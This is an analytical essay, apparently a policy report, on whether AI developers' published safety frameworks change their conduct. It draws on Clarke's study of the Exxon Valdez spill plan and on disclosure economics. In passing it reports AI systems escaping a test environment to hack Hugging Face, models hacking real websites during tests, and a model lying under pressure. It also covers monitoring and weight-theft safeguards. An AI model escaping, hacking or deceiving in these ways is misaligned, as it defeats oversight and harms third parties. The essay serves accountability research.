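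Clarke's idea came from the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill. On 24 March 1989, the tanker ran onto a reef in Prince William Sound, Alaska, and lost nearly 11 million gallons of oil. Alyeska, which represented the seven oil companies that owned the Alaska pipeline, was responsible for the immediate response and had a 248-page plan. According to Clarke's *Organizational Foresight and the Exxon Oil Spill* (1989), perhaps two-thirds of the plan consisted of maps and equipment lists. State regulators had insisted on a scenario for a large spill, and Alyeska wrote two pages in which it called such a spill "highly unlikely".

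| | Alyeska's scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Oil spilled | 200,000 barrels | About 260,000 barrels |
| First equipment reaches the tanker | Within 5 hours | After more than 10 hours |
| Wind | 5 knots | Calm at first, but 70 miles an hour by the third day |
| Coordination | Every agency knows its role, and communications never fail | Confusion about who was in charge |
| Chemicals to break up the oil | Aircraft bring them, presumably within 9 to 17 hours | 4,000 gallons were on hand, and the job needed nearly 500,000 |

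Alyeska expected to recover half the oil at sea and another 15 per cent from the shore. Yet Clarke says in *Lee Clarke on the Disaster Response—or Lack Thereof—in the Gulf*, written during the BP spill of 2010, that nobody had ever recovered even 20 per cent of a spill on open water. Alyeska's planners had taken assumptions that worked for small spills in sheltered water and applied them to a huge one.

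The plan also had little influence on Alyeska's daily work. When the tanker ran aground, the only barge that could carry floating barriers to it was awaiting replacement, and workers had unloaded the barriers. Local fishermen eventually protected an important salmon hatchery by pooling their money and buying barriers from as far away as Japan.

Clarke doesn't think greed is a sufficient explanation. Regulators had approved the plan, and 12 years without a catastrophe had persuaded nearly everyone involved that the system was safe. *The Exxon Valdez Oil Spill*, the official report to the president (Skinner and Reilly, 1989), concluded that the various spill plans had arguably reinforced "a dangerous complacency". Guillén complains that Clarke's book wavers over whether fantasy documents have no effect or make organisations less vigilant, and suspects the latter. Alyeska's decision in the early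 1980s to give its full-time spill team other duties fits that suspicion.

### Four questions to ask about a plan

The work of Meyer, Rowan and Clarke suggests four questions that a reader can ask about any safety plan:

1. Who has to do what, by when, and with what budget?
2. Have later decisions relied on it?
3. What result would count as failure?
4. Have its authors changed it after a surprise?

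The first question is not enough by itself. Alyeska's plan satisfied it by making one company responsible, giving a timetable in hours and listing the equipment. Asking the second would have exposed the problem with the barge, and asking the third would have shown that Alyeska had never considered a response that went badly.

Three public documents from AI developers give different answers:

| | OpenAI's "Planning for AGI and Beyond" (2023) | Google DeepMind's technical paper (2025) | Anthropic's roadmap (October 2026) |
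|---|---|---|---|
| People, dates and budget | No | No | Dates only |
| Used in later decisions | At least once | Hard to tell from outside | Yes |
| Definition of failure | No | Partial | For some goals |
| Changes after surprises | OpenAI published a new post | The paper fixed earlier gaps | Frequent |

OpenAI's post is about 2,000 words of principles. The company planned to use AI to help people check the work of more complex models, and later to develop better alignment techniques. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI acknowledged that it would need tests to show when its current techniques were failing, but the post describes no such test. Later in 2023, OpenAI set up its superintelligence team to build an automated alignment researcher, so the idea guided at least one decision. OpenAI disbanded the team in 2024. In a 2025 post, it described AGI as continuous progress instead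 of a single transformative moment, and readers have to work out how much of the 2023 plan survives.

Google DeepMind's paper is about 40 times as long but doesn't assign staff or deadlines. Its best feature is that tests could refute its arguments for safety. The team proposes to argue either that a model lacks a dangerous ability or that the company's controls would catch the model misbehaving. But the team lists measuring such arguments as an unsolved problem, so it can't yet say how much evidence is enough.

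The paper also shows that the team learned from its earlier work. In 2024, the team admitted that even perfect supervision during training would not be enough once a model encountered conditions unlike those it was trained on. It wanted to add training on deliberately difficult cases, estimates of the model's uncertainty, and monitoring, and the 2025 paper includes all three. The paper leaves out superintelligence, so unlike Alyeska's planners, the team doesn't assume that its methods will work on a much larger problem. It is less clear whether the paper affects Google's products, because a research team can write an agenda without having power over launches.

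Anthropic gives dates for all five goals on its roadmap but doesn't publish who is responsible for each or what it will spend. That information may be in the unredacted version, which goes to all full-time employees. The company uses the roadmap to make decisions, such as its change of security priorities in May. In October, it added goals for the physical security of data centres because it was building more of its own.

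Some of Anthropic's goals are easier to miss than others. It could easily have missed its goal of finding jailbreaks. Another goal is to publish, by 15 January 2027, either a proposal on how governments could target the pace of AI development or an explanation of why it decided against one. It could miss that goal only by publishing neither.

The biggest gap is in alignment. Since Anthropic retired its main alignment goal in October, it has had no dated goal specifically for alignment, only a plan to keep the public version of Claude's constitution up to date. Because the roadmap gives dates, readers can also see a possible timing problem that a statement of principles would not have revealed. Anthropic thinks its AI could plausibly automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027, but its broadest security goal isn't due until 1 July.

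### A legal document and a voluntary one

Since 1 January 2026, California has required large AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it. Anthropic wrote its Frontier Compliance Framework to meet this requirement and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document. Anthropic says it wants to keep the voluntary policy focused on its most central measures instead of expanding it to cover every legal obligation. The voluntary policy uses "catastrophic risk" in its ordinary sense, which includes dangers such as existential threats, and Anthropic deals with California's statutory definition separately.

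A legal duty to publish could push candid material out of the legal document. If the state can fine a company for departing from its framework, a careful lawyer will include only what the company is sure to do and leave ambitious goals and admissions of doubt for other documents. Anthropic's documents fit this pattern. It puts its goals in the roadmap, calling them "not hard commitments", and its frankest assessments in its risk reports, where it undertakes to acknowledge when a model poses significant risks, even if competitors' models are also dangerous.

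This doesn't prove that the law caused the split. Anthropic had a voluntary policy more than two years before the law took effect, and Karnofsky gives other reasons for introducing the roadmap and risk reports. Voluntary documents are also still partly subject to the law, because California forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk anywhere.

In some respects, the legal document covers more than the voluntary policy. When Anthropic introduced the legal document, it said the document covered cyberattacks and nuclear and radiological threats. Two months later, Anthropic removed nuclear and radiological weapons from the voluntary policy. Someone who read only the voluntary policy might wrongly conclude that the company had stopped assessing those dangers.

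The split matters most if Anthropic becomes less willing to be candid. It must publish a compliance framework as long as the law stands, but its board could vote to end the risk reports in their present form. Legislators could respond by requiring candid reports, but Alaska's regulators tried something similar when they made Alyeska write a scenario for a large oil spill, and the company produced two pages that assumed good weather.

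### The charge of vagueness

Yudkowsky and Soares call Anthropic's plans "vague and poorly thought through" in *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz complains more specifically that Anthropic promises to make a good argument for safety and then decides for itself what counts as one. Other companies are no more precise. The Future of Life Institute surveyed the strategies of seven developers in 2025 and found that none had estimated how likely its strategy was to succeed.

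One reply is that a public statement can bind a company's staff even if it was written for outsiders. Meyer and Rowan themselves thought that people who publicly support an official policy often work hard behind the scenes to keep it from failing. Karnofsky describes a similar effect at Anthropic in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. To make its models resist jailbreaks, the company needed help from many departments, including staff who ran its products, handled customer complaints, and worked with resellers. Many had other priorities, and the policy gave them a shared goal. Karnofsky concludes that policies that look frustratingly vague to outsiders can have a huge impact.

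But vagueness can confuse staff too. Karnofsky recalls that people disagreed about what one of Anthropic's security standards required. Some thought it meant preventing theft even by skilled employees with authorised access to the model weights, while others thought it required much less.

Another reply is that a single document has to serve several audiences. Anthropic wants its roadmap to coordinate its own staff, give other developers ideas, and show policymakers and customers where safety practices are heading. An engineer needs to know exactly which systems to change, but that information could also help an attacker, so Anthropic removes some of it from the public version. The public text may therefore be vaguer than the instructions staff follow.

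These replies weaken the critics' case, because a company that publishes a vague document may have a better one internally. They also weaken the case for treating published documents as evidence of what a company will do. If the details that guide the work are in an unredacted copy or an internal memo, outsiders can't judge the work from the public version, and a law requiring companies to publish more might only produce longer documents of the kind Clarke described. The replies weaken the case for secrecy too, since a general outline gives competitors very little to copy.

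The most useful plan may be one a company never meant to publish. In March 2026, Anthropic's staff finished an internal report on how the company could improve its safeguards by changing which data it keeps and for how long. The report went to the company's leaders, and partly because of it, Anthropic began a major project to change how it retains data for some future models. In May, Anthropic removed the subject from its roadmap, saying other internal processes would keep the work moving without a public deadline. It promised to explain its thinking publicly later. For now, outsiders know the report exists and influenced a decision, but not what it recommended.

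## Has publishing safety frameworks changed what developers do?

A developer that takes safety seriously will probably publish a safety framework and also take precautions, so finding the two together doesn't show that one caused the other. To measure the effect of publishing, we would have to know what the same developer would have done with the same models if it had published nothing, which nobody can observe. Since 2023, models have also become more dangerous, several have caused serious incidents, and companies have faced new laws and lawsuits. Any of these could make a company more careful.

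Some evidence can still help, including a developer's delayed releases, safeguards that cost it money or lost it customers, breaches it reported, and decisions it said were based on its framework. But each could have another explanation. A company may delay a model because the model isn't ready, or cite its framework for something it had already decided to do.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz (2026) expects a leading developer to change a threshold, or find another way round it, if a model crosses it but seems harmless. If a model is obviously dangerous but hasn't technically crossed the threshold, Mowshowitz expects the developer to act as if it had. If these predictions are right, developers follow their own judgement and their frameworks have little effect. The best evidence against this view would be a developer obeying a burdensome rule that it would otherwise have thought unnecessary.

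### Anthropic's stronger safeguards

Anthropic's policy required a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons, such as biological ones. Anthropic activated these protections when it released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025. It hadn't established that the model could give this help, but it acted because it could no longer argue convincingly that the model couldn't. Nine months later, even after a large randomised trial, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

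A company that relied only on its own judgement might have waited for that evidence. Anthropic instead accepted filters that sometimes block harmless requests and annoy customers. OpenAI took similar precautions with ChatGPT agent in July 2025, as did Google with Gemini 2.5 Deep Think in August. All three companies had published frameworks that covered biological weapons. But their models were improving at about the same rate, so they might have added the safeguards that summer even without the frameworks.

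Karnofsky says that researchers at Anthropic gave priority to the new filters largely because the policy called for models that resist jailbreaks. He believes Anthropic would not have made its models as resistant without something very like the policy.

The policy also led Anthropic to limit how much data can leave the systems that hold its model weights. The weights are large, so a limit makes them slow to steal. If they filled 2 terabytes and the limit were 20 gigabytes a day, a thief would need 100 days to copy them, and the company would have that long to notice. Karnofsky considers the limits a reasonable bet, but worries that the focus on model weights drew effort away from less glamorous security work. He is also unsure whether jailbreak resistance was worth the effort it took.

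Karnofsky also describes an effect that depends more on publication. When Anthropic activated the protections, it published a report explaining why it thought they met its standard. Later, when staff were deciding whether to exempt particular customers from the filters or change how the filters worked, somebody would often point out that the company would have to explain the change in the next update to the report.

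Karnofsky had a stake in the matter, since he gave this account while defending the rewrite he had led. His praise is more believable because he also expressed doubts about the benefits, but his complaints about the old policy supported his case for replacing it.

### The insider footnote

On 14 May, eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the range of threats covered by the security standard it was about to activate. The standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning very capable employees working for a foreign government. Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state, and described the change as a minor revision.

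The timing fits Mowshowitz's view that a company will change a rule it can't conveniently meet. Karnofsky has since said that stopping skilled employees with authorised access from stealing the weights would have been unrealistic in the time available. Yet the change suggests that the wording mattered to Anthropic, because a company that planned to ignore its standard wouldn't have needed to narrow it. The published standard probably influenced what Anthropic did about outside attackers, but it didn't make the company solve the harder problem of insider theft before releasing the model.

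### What Anthropic did about its own breaches

In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and reported four lapses, including the late tests. Its responses were as follows:

| Lapse | What Anthropic changed |
|---|---|
| It finished a round of tests three days after the three-month deadline | It clarified the deadline and allowed six months between rounds |
| It replaced some tests of autonomy without updating the policy that described them | It clarified the policy and said it would resolve ambiguities earlier in future |
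| It left standard techniques for drawing out a model's abilities out of some tests | It began to track these gaps systematically |
| In one area, it didn't design its tests to provide the safety margin the policy called for | It noted in the policy that it couldn't yet predict the margin confidently |

Anthropic mostly responded by changing the policy, except in the third case, where it mainly changed how it tested its models. The policy changes may have been sensible, since Anthropic said that the three extra days had produced better tests and that a longer interval would avoid rushed ones. But a company that reports a breach and then relaxes the rule hasn't shown that the rule constrains it.

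Anthropic disclosed a much more serious failure in August 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the bioweapon filters Anthropic had activated in May 2025 didn't run on the platforms where contractors give feedback on its models. About 50,000 people had access, and they produced around 133 million exchanges before Anthropic fixed the problem in April 2026. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the filters and the logging that would have revealed the gap.

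Anthropic then had a model search the transcripts for harmful biological content. Staff read the 62 high-risk transcripts that didn't come from Anthropic's own teams or deliberate testing, and found no clearly concerning misuse. The company thinks it very unlikely that the gap increased the risk in practice, but says the discovery makes it more likely that there are similar problems it doesn't know about.

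Anthropic published its first risk report in February, while the filters were still off. The report hadn't considered the contractor platforms, so preparing a public assessment didn't lead Anthropic to find the gap. When it later found the gap, it raised its estimate of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low". It said it disclosed such failures partly so that other developers would check for the same ones.

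Mowshowitz was at first sceptical of risk reports but came to value them because Anthropic was revealing alarming facts that it didn't have to disclose. Outsiders know more about what goes wrong because of the reports, but nobody knows whether the reports have made failures less common, because there is no comparable record of earlier failures.

Outsiders have also used the policy to look for smaller breaches. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos*, a LessWrong post, argues that the company probably published its analysis of Claude Mythos Preview later than its policy required. The writer considers this a nitpick and thinks Anthropic could defend part of the timing under some readings of the policy.

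### OpenAI before and after the Hugging Face breach

In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first OpenAI model to reach the "High" level for cybersecurity. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that the model could fully automate cyberattacks, but still applied its most extensive cybersecurity safeguards so far. As with Anthropic's activation, a threshold may have encouraged this precaution.

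OpenAI's framework also called for safeguards against models rated High that act deceptively or sabotage safety research. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused the company of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without these safeguards, in breach of both the framework and California law. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the safeguards were required only for models that could also work alone for long periods. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which sets out the Midas Project's findings, Gallagher reports that OpenAI admitted it had no robust way to test for that ability.

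In July, two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, reportedly after working by themselves for days. Constantin notes that OpenAI later admitted it hadn't been monitoring the model that escaped. By then, the Midas Project had been complaining about missing safeguards for five months. The group could cite the public framework in its complaint, but the safeguards were still missing.

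The breach also raised the question of whether OpenAI had already passed the point at which it had promised to stop. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, quotes several experts who thought the models met the definition of "Critical". OpenAI didn't answer directly. Tyler Johnson, founder of the Midas Project, thought the models met the definition on a plain reading, but conceded that OpenAI could dispute it. The definition refers to flaws "of all severity levels", and it was unclear whether the flaws the models had used were severe enough.

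OpenAI then took several costly measures. Its August statement makes it possible to separate some effects of the breach from those of the framework:

| What OpenAI did | What prompted it |
|---|---|
| Temporarily stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet | The Hugging Face breach |
| Monitored every use of its Astra model with tools, not just training and tests | Its finding on 7 August that Astra might have reached the Critical level |
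| Paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer | Both, along with rapid progress in its research |

The extra monitoring of Astra is the best evidence in OpenAI's record that a safety framework changed what the company did. OpenAI required this monitoring specifically for Astra after deciding that the model might have crossed a published threshold.

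Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the pause as the first time the company had paused any of its development over safety. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were not "a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", though the Hugging Face breach had made the work more urgent. In February, Karnofsky had written that he didn't believe any leading developer would slow down significantly on its own because of a safety framework. OpenAI's pause is only weak evidence against that prediction, because it was short and followed a breach that would have alarmed any company.

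A developer may also take a costly precaution that its framework doesn't require. In April 2026, Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview because the model was so good at hacking. Its policy had no threshold for cyberattacks, and GovAI notes that the February rewrite had removed the references to them. Anthropic's leaders seem to have acted on their own view of the danger.

News of an accident can also change what another company does. OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face breach led Anthropic to review its own past tests. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic found 141,006 runs in which its models had internet access by mistake, including three in which they had hacked real websites. Anthropic hadn't noticed at the time, and its own framework hadn't led it to find these incidents. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic describes extending its monitoring to most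 of the AI agents it uses internally. It also asked outside organisations that test its models with reduced safeguards to commit to a set of good practices.

### Google, xAI and Meta

Several developers have released models without a system card, the most basic of their safety documents. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published a model card, its version of a system card, about three weeks later. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card because it didn't consider the model to be at the frontier. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published its card in August, after researchers at rival companies had criticised the omission. When a card is late, people use the model before outsiders can see the test results, though the delay doesn't prove that the developer skipped the tests.

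A dispute over Google's Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini spends longer on hard problems, shows how hard this can be to judge. In its framework, Google promises new evaluations after "a material increase in performance". In February 2026, it released a Deep Think update that scored 84.6 per cent on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. Gallagher reports that the Midas Project asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that further evaluations had confirmed it was safe.

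A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had already been running on this new model. If so, and Google had done the extra evaluations, it may have followed its framework on testing without telling outsiders. If it hadn't done them, users had access for a week to a new frontier model released based on its predecessor's tests.

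xAI's breach is easier to see because its rule contained a number. In August 2025, six months after the deadline it had accepted in Seoul, xAI published a full framework. It would not release a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. About a week later, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9 per cent. Drew, in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*, reported the breach. xAI argued that the threshold didn't apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher replies that losing control of a model may be more likely when it can act for itself, as coding models do. xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49 per cent. The company may have worked to get below its threshold, or the model may have done so by chance.

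Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute said nobody could catch Meta breaking its framework in this way, because the company doesn't disclose its thresholds. They also complained that the framework gives Meta's board no power over releases. Even so, they found that Meta had tested its models more and published a fuller framework, and raised its overall grade from D to D+. Meta may have improved because it had a framework, but it was also approaching legal deadlines in the United States and Europe.

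Of the commitments in these frameworks, the promise to pause has held up least well. The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if a model approached a dangerous threshold. None of the four had announced a pause under the earlier versions. These pledges were potentially the most expensive in the frameworks, and publishing them didn't stop the companies from weakening or dropping them before they applied.

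### What the scoring studies measure

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of whether AI companies keep their promises. It divides eight commitments that companies made to the White House from 2023 onwards into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. Two researchers independently scored each of 16 companies on what it had disclosed by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76 per cent of the answers and settled the rest with their colleagues.

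The companies studied scored 53 per cent on average. OpenAI scored 83 per cent, Anthropic 80, Google 77, Meta 67 and Apple 13. xAI was not included. The average score for protecting model weights was only 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were the only companies in the study that had published safety frameworks by then, and they took the top three places. This doesn't prove that frameworks work, because companies that cared more about safety may have been quicker to publish them. The researchers also gave credit only for what a company had disclosed, so a secretive company with excellent safeguards would have scored badly. Microsoft had no published framework yet, but its score for protecting model weights equalled OpenAI's and Anthropic's.

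A company could also earn a point while doing things that worked against the commitment. Meta got credit for protecting children because it worked with child safety organisations, although its encrypted messaging makes sexual exploitation harder to detect. The White House had set up no way to find out whether companies had changed anything. To help show this, Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they did to meet each commitment within about six months.

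Developers' promise in Seoul to publish safety frameworks was more specific. Only three had published one before the summit, and twelve had by late 2025, though *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China (2025)* notes that none of the three Chinese signatories had. The summit and Anthropic's example probably led more companies to publish, but this doesn't show that their safeguards changed.

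*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed all twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, drawing on risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was only about 18 per cent. A company that combined the best practices of all twelve would have scored 54 per cent, so most could improve considerably just by copying their competitors.

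The 2026 AI Safety Index covers conduct as well as documents. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June. The five companies with frameworks averaged about 1.8 out of 4.3, and the four without averaged about 0.6. Part of this gap is automatic, because the index awards marks for the frameworks themselves and for sharing information. xAI, which has a framework, scored lower than Z.ai and Alibaba, which don't. The Future of Life Institute says it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume that their official reports are true.

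An audit could check some of those claims, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found few outside assessments of whether developers follow their frameworks, and no standard audits. Anthropic has an outside party check its main procedural commitments every year. That check can establish whether the company published a report on time, but not whether it would have taken the same precautions without the policy. METR (2026) reviewed the analysis of risks from automated research in Anthropic's first risk report, and expected the company to revise the public version. METR did not audit compliance with the whole policy in that review.

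### Having a policy and publishing it

Much of Karnofsky's evidence would apply equally if Anthropic had kept its policy private. Staff would still have had a common goal, a senior official to coordinate the work, and leaders who wanted it done. Even the report on the 2025 safeguards was for the board as well as the public. Some staff who worried about explaining a change in the next version may have been thinking of the board rather than the public.

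Publishing a safety framework lets outsiders look for breaches and adds the risk of public embarrassment. The Midas Project has used published frameworks to challenge OpenAI, Google and xAI, which mostly responded by defending their reading of the rules. This pressure may work better before a decision, when staff can still change course, but outsiders rarely hear about the bad ideas a company dropped.

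A fairer test would compare public and private goals within a single company. Anthropic made one such comparison possible when it took its data-retention project off the public roadmap. If the project then fell further behind schedule than similar projects with public deadlines, that would suggest that publishing had helped. One project would prove little, but a reviewer with access to a company's internal plans could compare dozens of goals this way, as long as the company hadn't simply published the ones it expected to meet.

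## How to judge a plan that outsiders cannot read

Anthropic and Z.ai have both told the Future of Life Institute that they have an internal plan for keeping AGI under control. When a company says it has a plan but cannot publish it, outsiders have to decide how much to believe. Economists have studied how to interpret a statement that nobody can check, and what to conclude when a company could prove something but chooses not to.

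### When cheap talk is worth listening to

A statement is cheap talk if the speaker gives up nothing by making it and nobody can check it. Listeners can always ignore it, and then the speaker has no reason to be truthful. But *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that cheap talk can be informative if the speaker and the listener want similar things. The speaker conveys a rough range instead of an exact value, and can be more precise when their interests are closer.

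Suppose a plan's quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Officials want their trust in the developer to match the plan's quality, and the developer wants that trust to be higher by a small amount, *b*. Officials can't believe an exact figure, because the developer would inflate it. But if *b* is 0.1, they can believe the developer when it says only whether its plan is above or below 0.3. They would then set their trust at 0.65 or 0.15, the averages of the two ranges. A developer with a plan of quality 0.2 wants trust of 0.3, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so it truthfully says that its plan is below 0.3.

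Wolitzky (2024) sets out this version of the model in *Cheap Talk*. In it, the developer can convey *n* different levels of quality only if

2*n*(*n* − 1)*b* < 1

With *b* = 0.01, it can convey up to seven levels. If *b* is 0.25 or more, it can convey nothing.

Wolitzky notes that cheap talk is also useless when the listener only has to say yes or no and the speaker always wants a yes. A public claim to have a plan is close to this case, because a company without a good plan wants regulators and customers to believe it has one just as much as a company with a good plan does. The same company might be more candid with a security agency that could help protect its model weights, since the agency can only help with weaknesses it knows about.

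Outsiders can sometimes learn more by asking for a comparison. In one of Wolitzky's examples, a seller has two goods, and the buyer will take at most one. The seller earns the same from either, so it can truthfully say which is better. This raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. A regulator could ask a developer to rank the parts of its plan from strongest to weakest. The ranking would be less reliable if the developer particularly wanted trust in one part, for instance because a product launch depended on it.

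### How far the claim should move an outsider

Most real claims carry some penalty if they are false. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2009) treats cheap talk, which carries no such penalty, and fully checkable disclosure as two ends of a range. A company that falsely claims to have a good plan could face a lawsuit or an angry resignation, so some companies without one will not make the claim.

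Suppose an outsider starts with a probability of 0.30 that a developer has a good plan. Developers that have one say so 95 per cent of the time, and those that don't still say so 80 per cent of the time. After hearing the claim, the outsider should put the probability at

(0.30 × 0.95) / (0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.80) ≈ 0.34

The claim is very little evidence that the plan is good, because almost everyone would make it. Suppose an independent expert reads the plan, and that this expert endorses 80 per cent of good plans and 20 per cent of others. An endorsement is then four times as likely if the plan is good.

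| What the outsider learns | Probability of a good plan |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.30 |
| The developer says it has a good plan | 0.34 |
| The developer is asked and doesn't say so | 0.10 |
| The developer says so, and the expert endorses the plan | 0.67 |
| The developer says so, and the expert refuses to endorse it | 0.11 |

Outsiders learn the most when a company doesn't make the claim, so it is worth asking every developer, even though most will say yes.

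The developer's word alone could raise the probability that it has a good plan to 0.67 if only 20 per cent of developers without one were willing to claim one. Penalties for lying could help keep that share low, but only if the claims are specific enough to be proved false. A prosecutor could hardly disprove "we have a robust plan", but could much more easily disprove "our board approved a written plan in March, and it covers what we will do if a model sabotages our research".

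### Why silence can count as an admission

A developer that publishes its plan no longer has to ask outsiders to take its word for it. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) considered a salesman who can hide facts about a product but can't misstate them. The salesman earns more when the buyer buys more, and the buyer can tell when the salesman is hiding something. Milgrom showed that the buyer responds with "extreme skepticism", assuming that any hidden fact is very unfavourable, so the salesman does best by revealing everything. Sanford Grossman independently reached the same result, which economists call unravelling.

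Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* explains the steps with an example about students who choose whether to reveal their grades. The same steps apply to safety plans. Suppose only developers with plans better than 0.9 publish them. The hidden plans then average 0.45, so every silent developer with a plan above 0.45 will publish to avoid being mistaken for an average silent one. The remaining hidden plans average about 0.23, which prompts more developers to publish. This continues until only a developer with the worst possible plan has nothing to gain from publishing.

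Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only a few facts. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that everything left out is no better than the weakest fact reported. Readers of a confidential plan's public summary should reason the same way. If a developer picks five safeguards to describe, they should assume that the rest are no stronger than the weakest of the five, unless the developer gives a believable reason for its choice.

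According to *Disclosure models* (2025), a set of lecture notes from Duke University, unravelling depends on the assumptions that everyone knows the company has the information and that disclosing it costs nothing. Either assumption may be false for AI safety plans.

### What changes when publishing is costly

Suppose that publishing costs every developer the same amount *c*, perhaps because rivals learn something or plaintiffs get new evidence. A developer with a plan of quality *x* gets *x* − *c* if it publishes. If it stays silent, outsiders give it the average quality of the hidden plans. Let *T* be the quality at which a developer doesn't mind which it does. The hidden plans are those between 0 and *T*, so they average *T*/2, and

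*T* − *c* = *T*/2

This gives *T* = 2*c*. Developers hide plans worth less than 2*c*, and the hidden plans average *c*.

| Cost of publishing | Plans that stay hidden | Average quality of hidden plans |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Only the worst possible plan | 0 |
| 0.1 | Those below 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 0.3 | Those below 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 or more | All of them | 0.5 |

When the cost of publishing is high, even developers with fairly good plans keep quiet, so outsiders have less reason to think badly of a silent developer. This gives developers a reason to exaggerate the cost. Suppose the true cost is 0.1, but developers have persuaded everyone that it is 0.3. Outsiders then assume that a silent developer's plan is worth 0.3. A developer will now publish only if its plan is worth more than 0.4, so plans worth between 0.2 and 0.4 are hidden too. The hidden plans average 0.2, so outsiders overrate them by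 half.

Developers also have a shared interest in secrecy. Smith points out that a firm would prefer to commit in advance never to disclose, because disclosure doesn't raise the market's opinion of firms on average. In the example with a cost of 0.1, publication moves trust from weak plans to strong ones, but average trust stays at 0.5. Because 80 per cent of developers publish, the cost averages 0.08 across all developers. They would therefore do better to agree, before knowing how good their plans will be, that none of them will publish. Smith adds that disclosure may still benefit society when the cost comes from competitors learning something, such as a safeguard they can copy.

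No major developer has published an end-to-end plan. In this model, that happens only if publishing costs at least 0.5, or half the difference between the worst plan and the best. The cost might really be that high, but it is relative to what a developer gains when people think well of its plan. If customers and regulators hardly reward a good plan, even a small cost will stop every developer from publishing. A government that wanted more published plans could increase the reward, for instance by requiring a credible plan from any company bidding for a large contract.

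Officials can also test a company's claim about what it would lose by publishing its plan if they offer it a way to prove the plan's worth at a smaller loss. Suppose a company says it would lose 0.3 by publishing, and officials offer a confidential review that would judge the plan just as accurately but lose the company only 0.05. By the same calculation, companies that still refuse have plans worth less than 0.1, with an average of 0.05. Refusing the review is therefore much stronger evidence of a poor plan than refusing to publish.

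### Five ways to support the claim

A developer that won't publish its plan can still do more than ask for trust.

| What the developer offers | What it can prove | How a developer with a poor plan could offer it too |
|---|---|---|
| A reviewer's public verdict | A qualified reader thinks the plan is good | Choose a friendly reviewer |
| Access for hundreds of staff | The plan exists and roughly matches the company's description | Hire people who share its assumptions |
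| A dated cryptographic fingerprint | The text existed on that date and hasn't changed since | Make fingerprints of several plans and reveal the one that looks best later |
| Visible spending | The company will pay for some of the plan's steps | Buy things it wanted anyway |
| Past statements that came true | The company usually describes itself accurately | Make only safe statements |

Only the reviewer's verdict bears directly on whether the plan is good. The verdict is more useful if readers can tell how much of it they have to take on trust. In METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which covers part of an Anthropic risk report, the reviewers try to mark each conclusion that draws on evidence the public can't see. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where noted, no further redacted information was important to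 its conclusions. But somebody has to ask for a verdict, and Mowshowitz noted that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review of the company's August 2026 risk report and had not done so.

Sharing a plan widely with staff makes it harder to lie about. Anthropic promises to show its unredacted risk reports to at least 200 employees, and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop staff from raising safety concerns publicly. Suppose a company did the same with its plan but described it falsely to the public, and each reader had an independent 1 per cent chance of exposing the lie. With five readers, the chance that at least one would do so is about 5 per cent. With 200, it is

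1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

The real figure would be lower, because colleagues have similar reasons to keep quiet. They may own shares in the company, fear for their jobs, or believe that it is the most responsible developer. A company that lets 200 employees read its plan will also struggle to argue that the plan is too sensitive for three outside experts.

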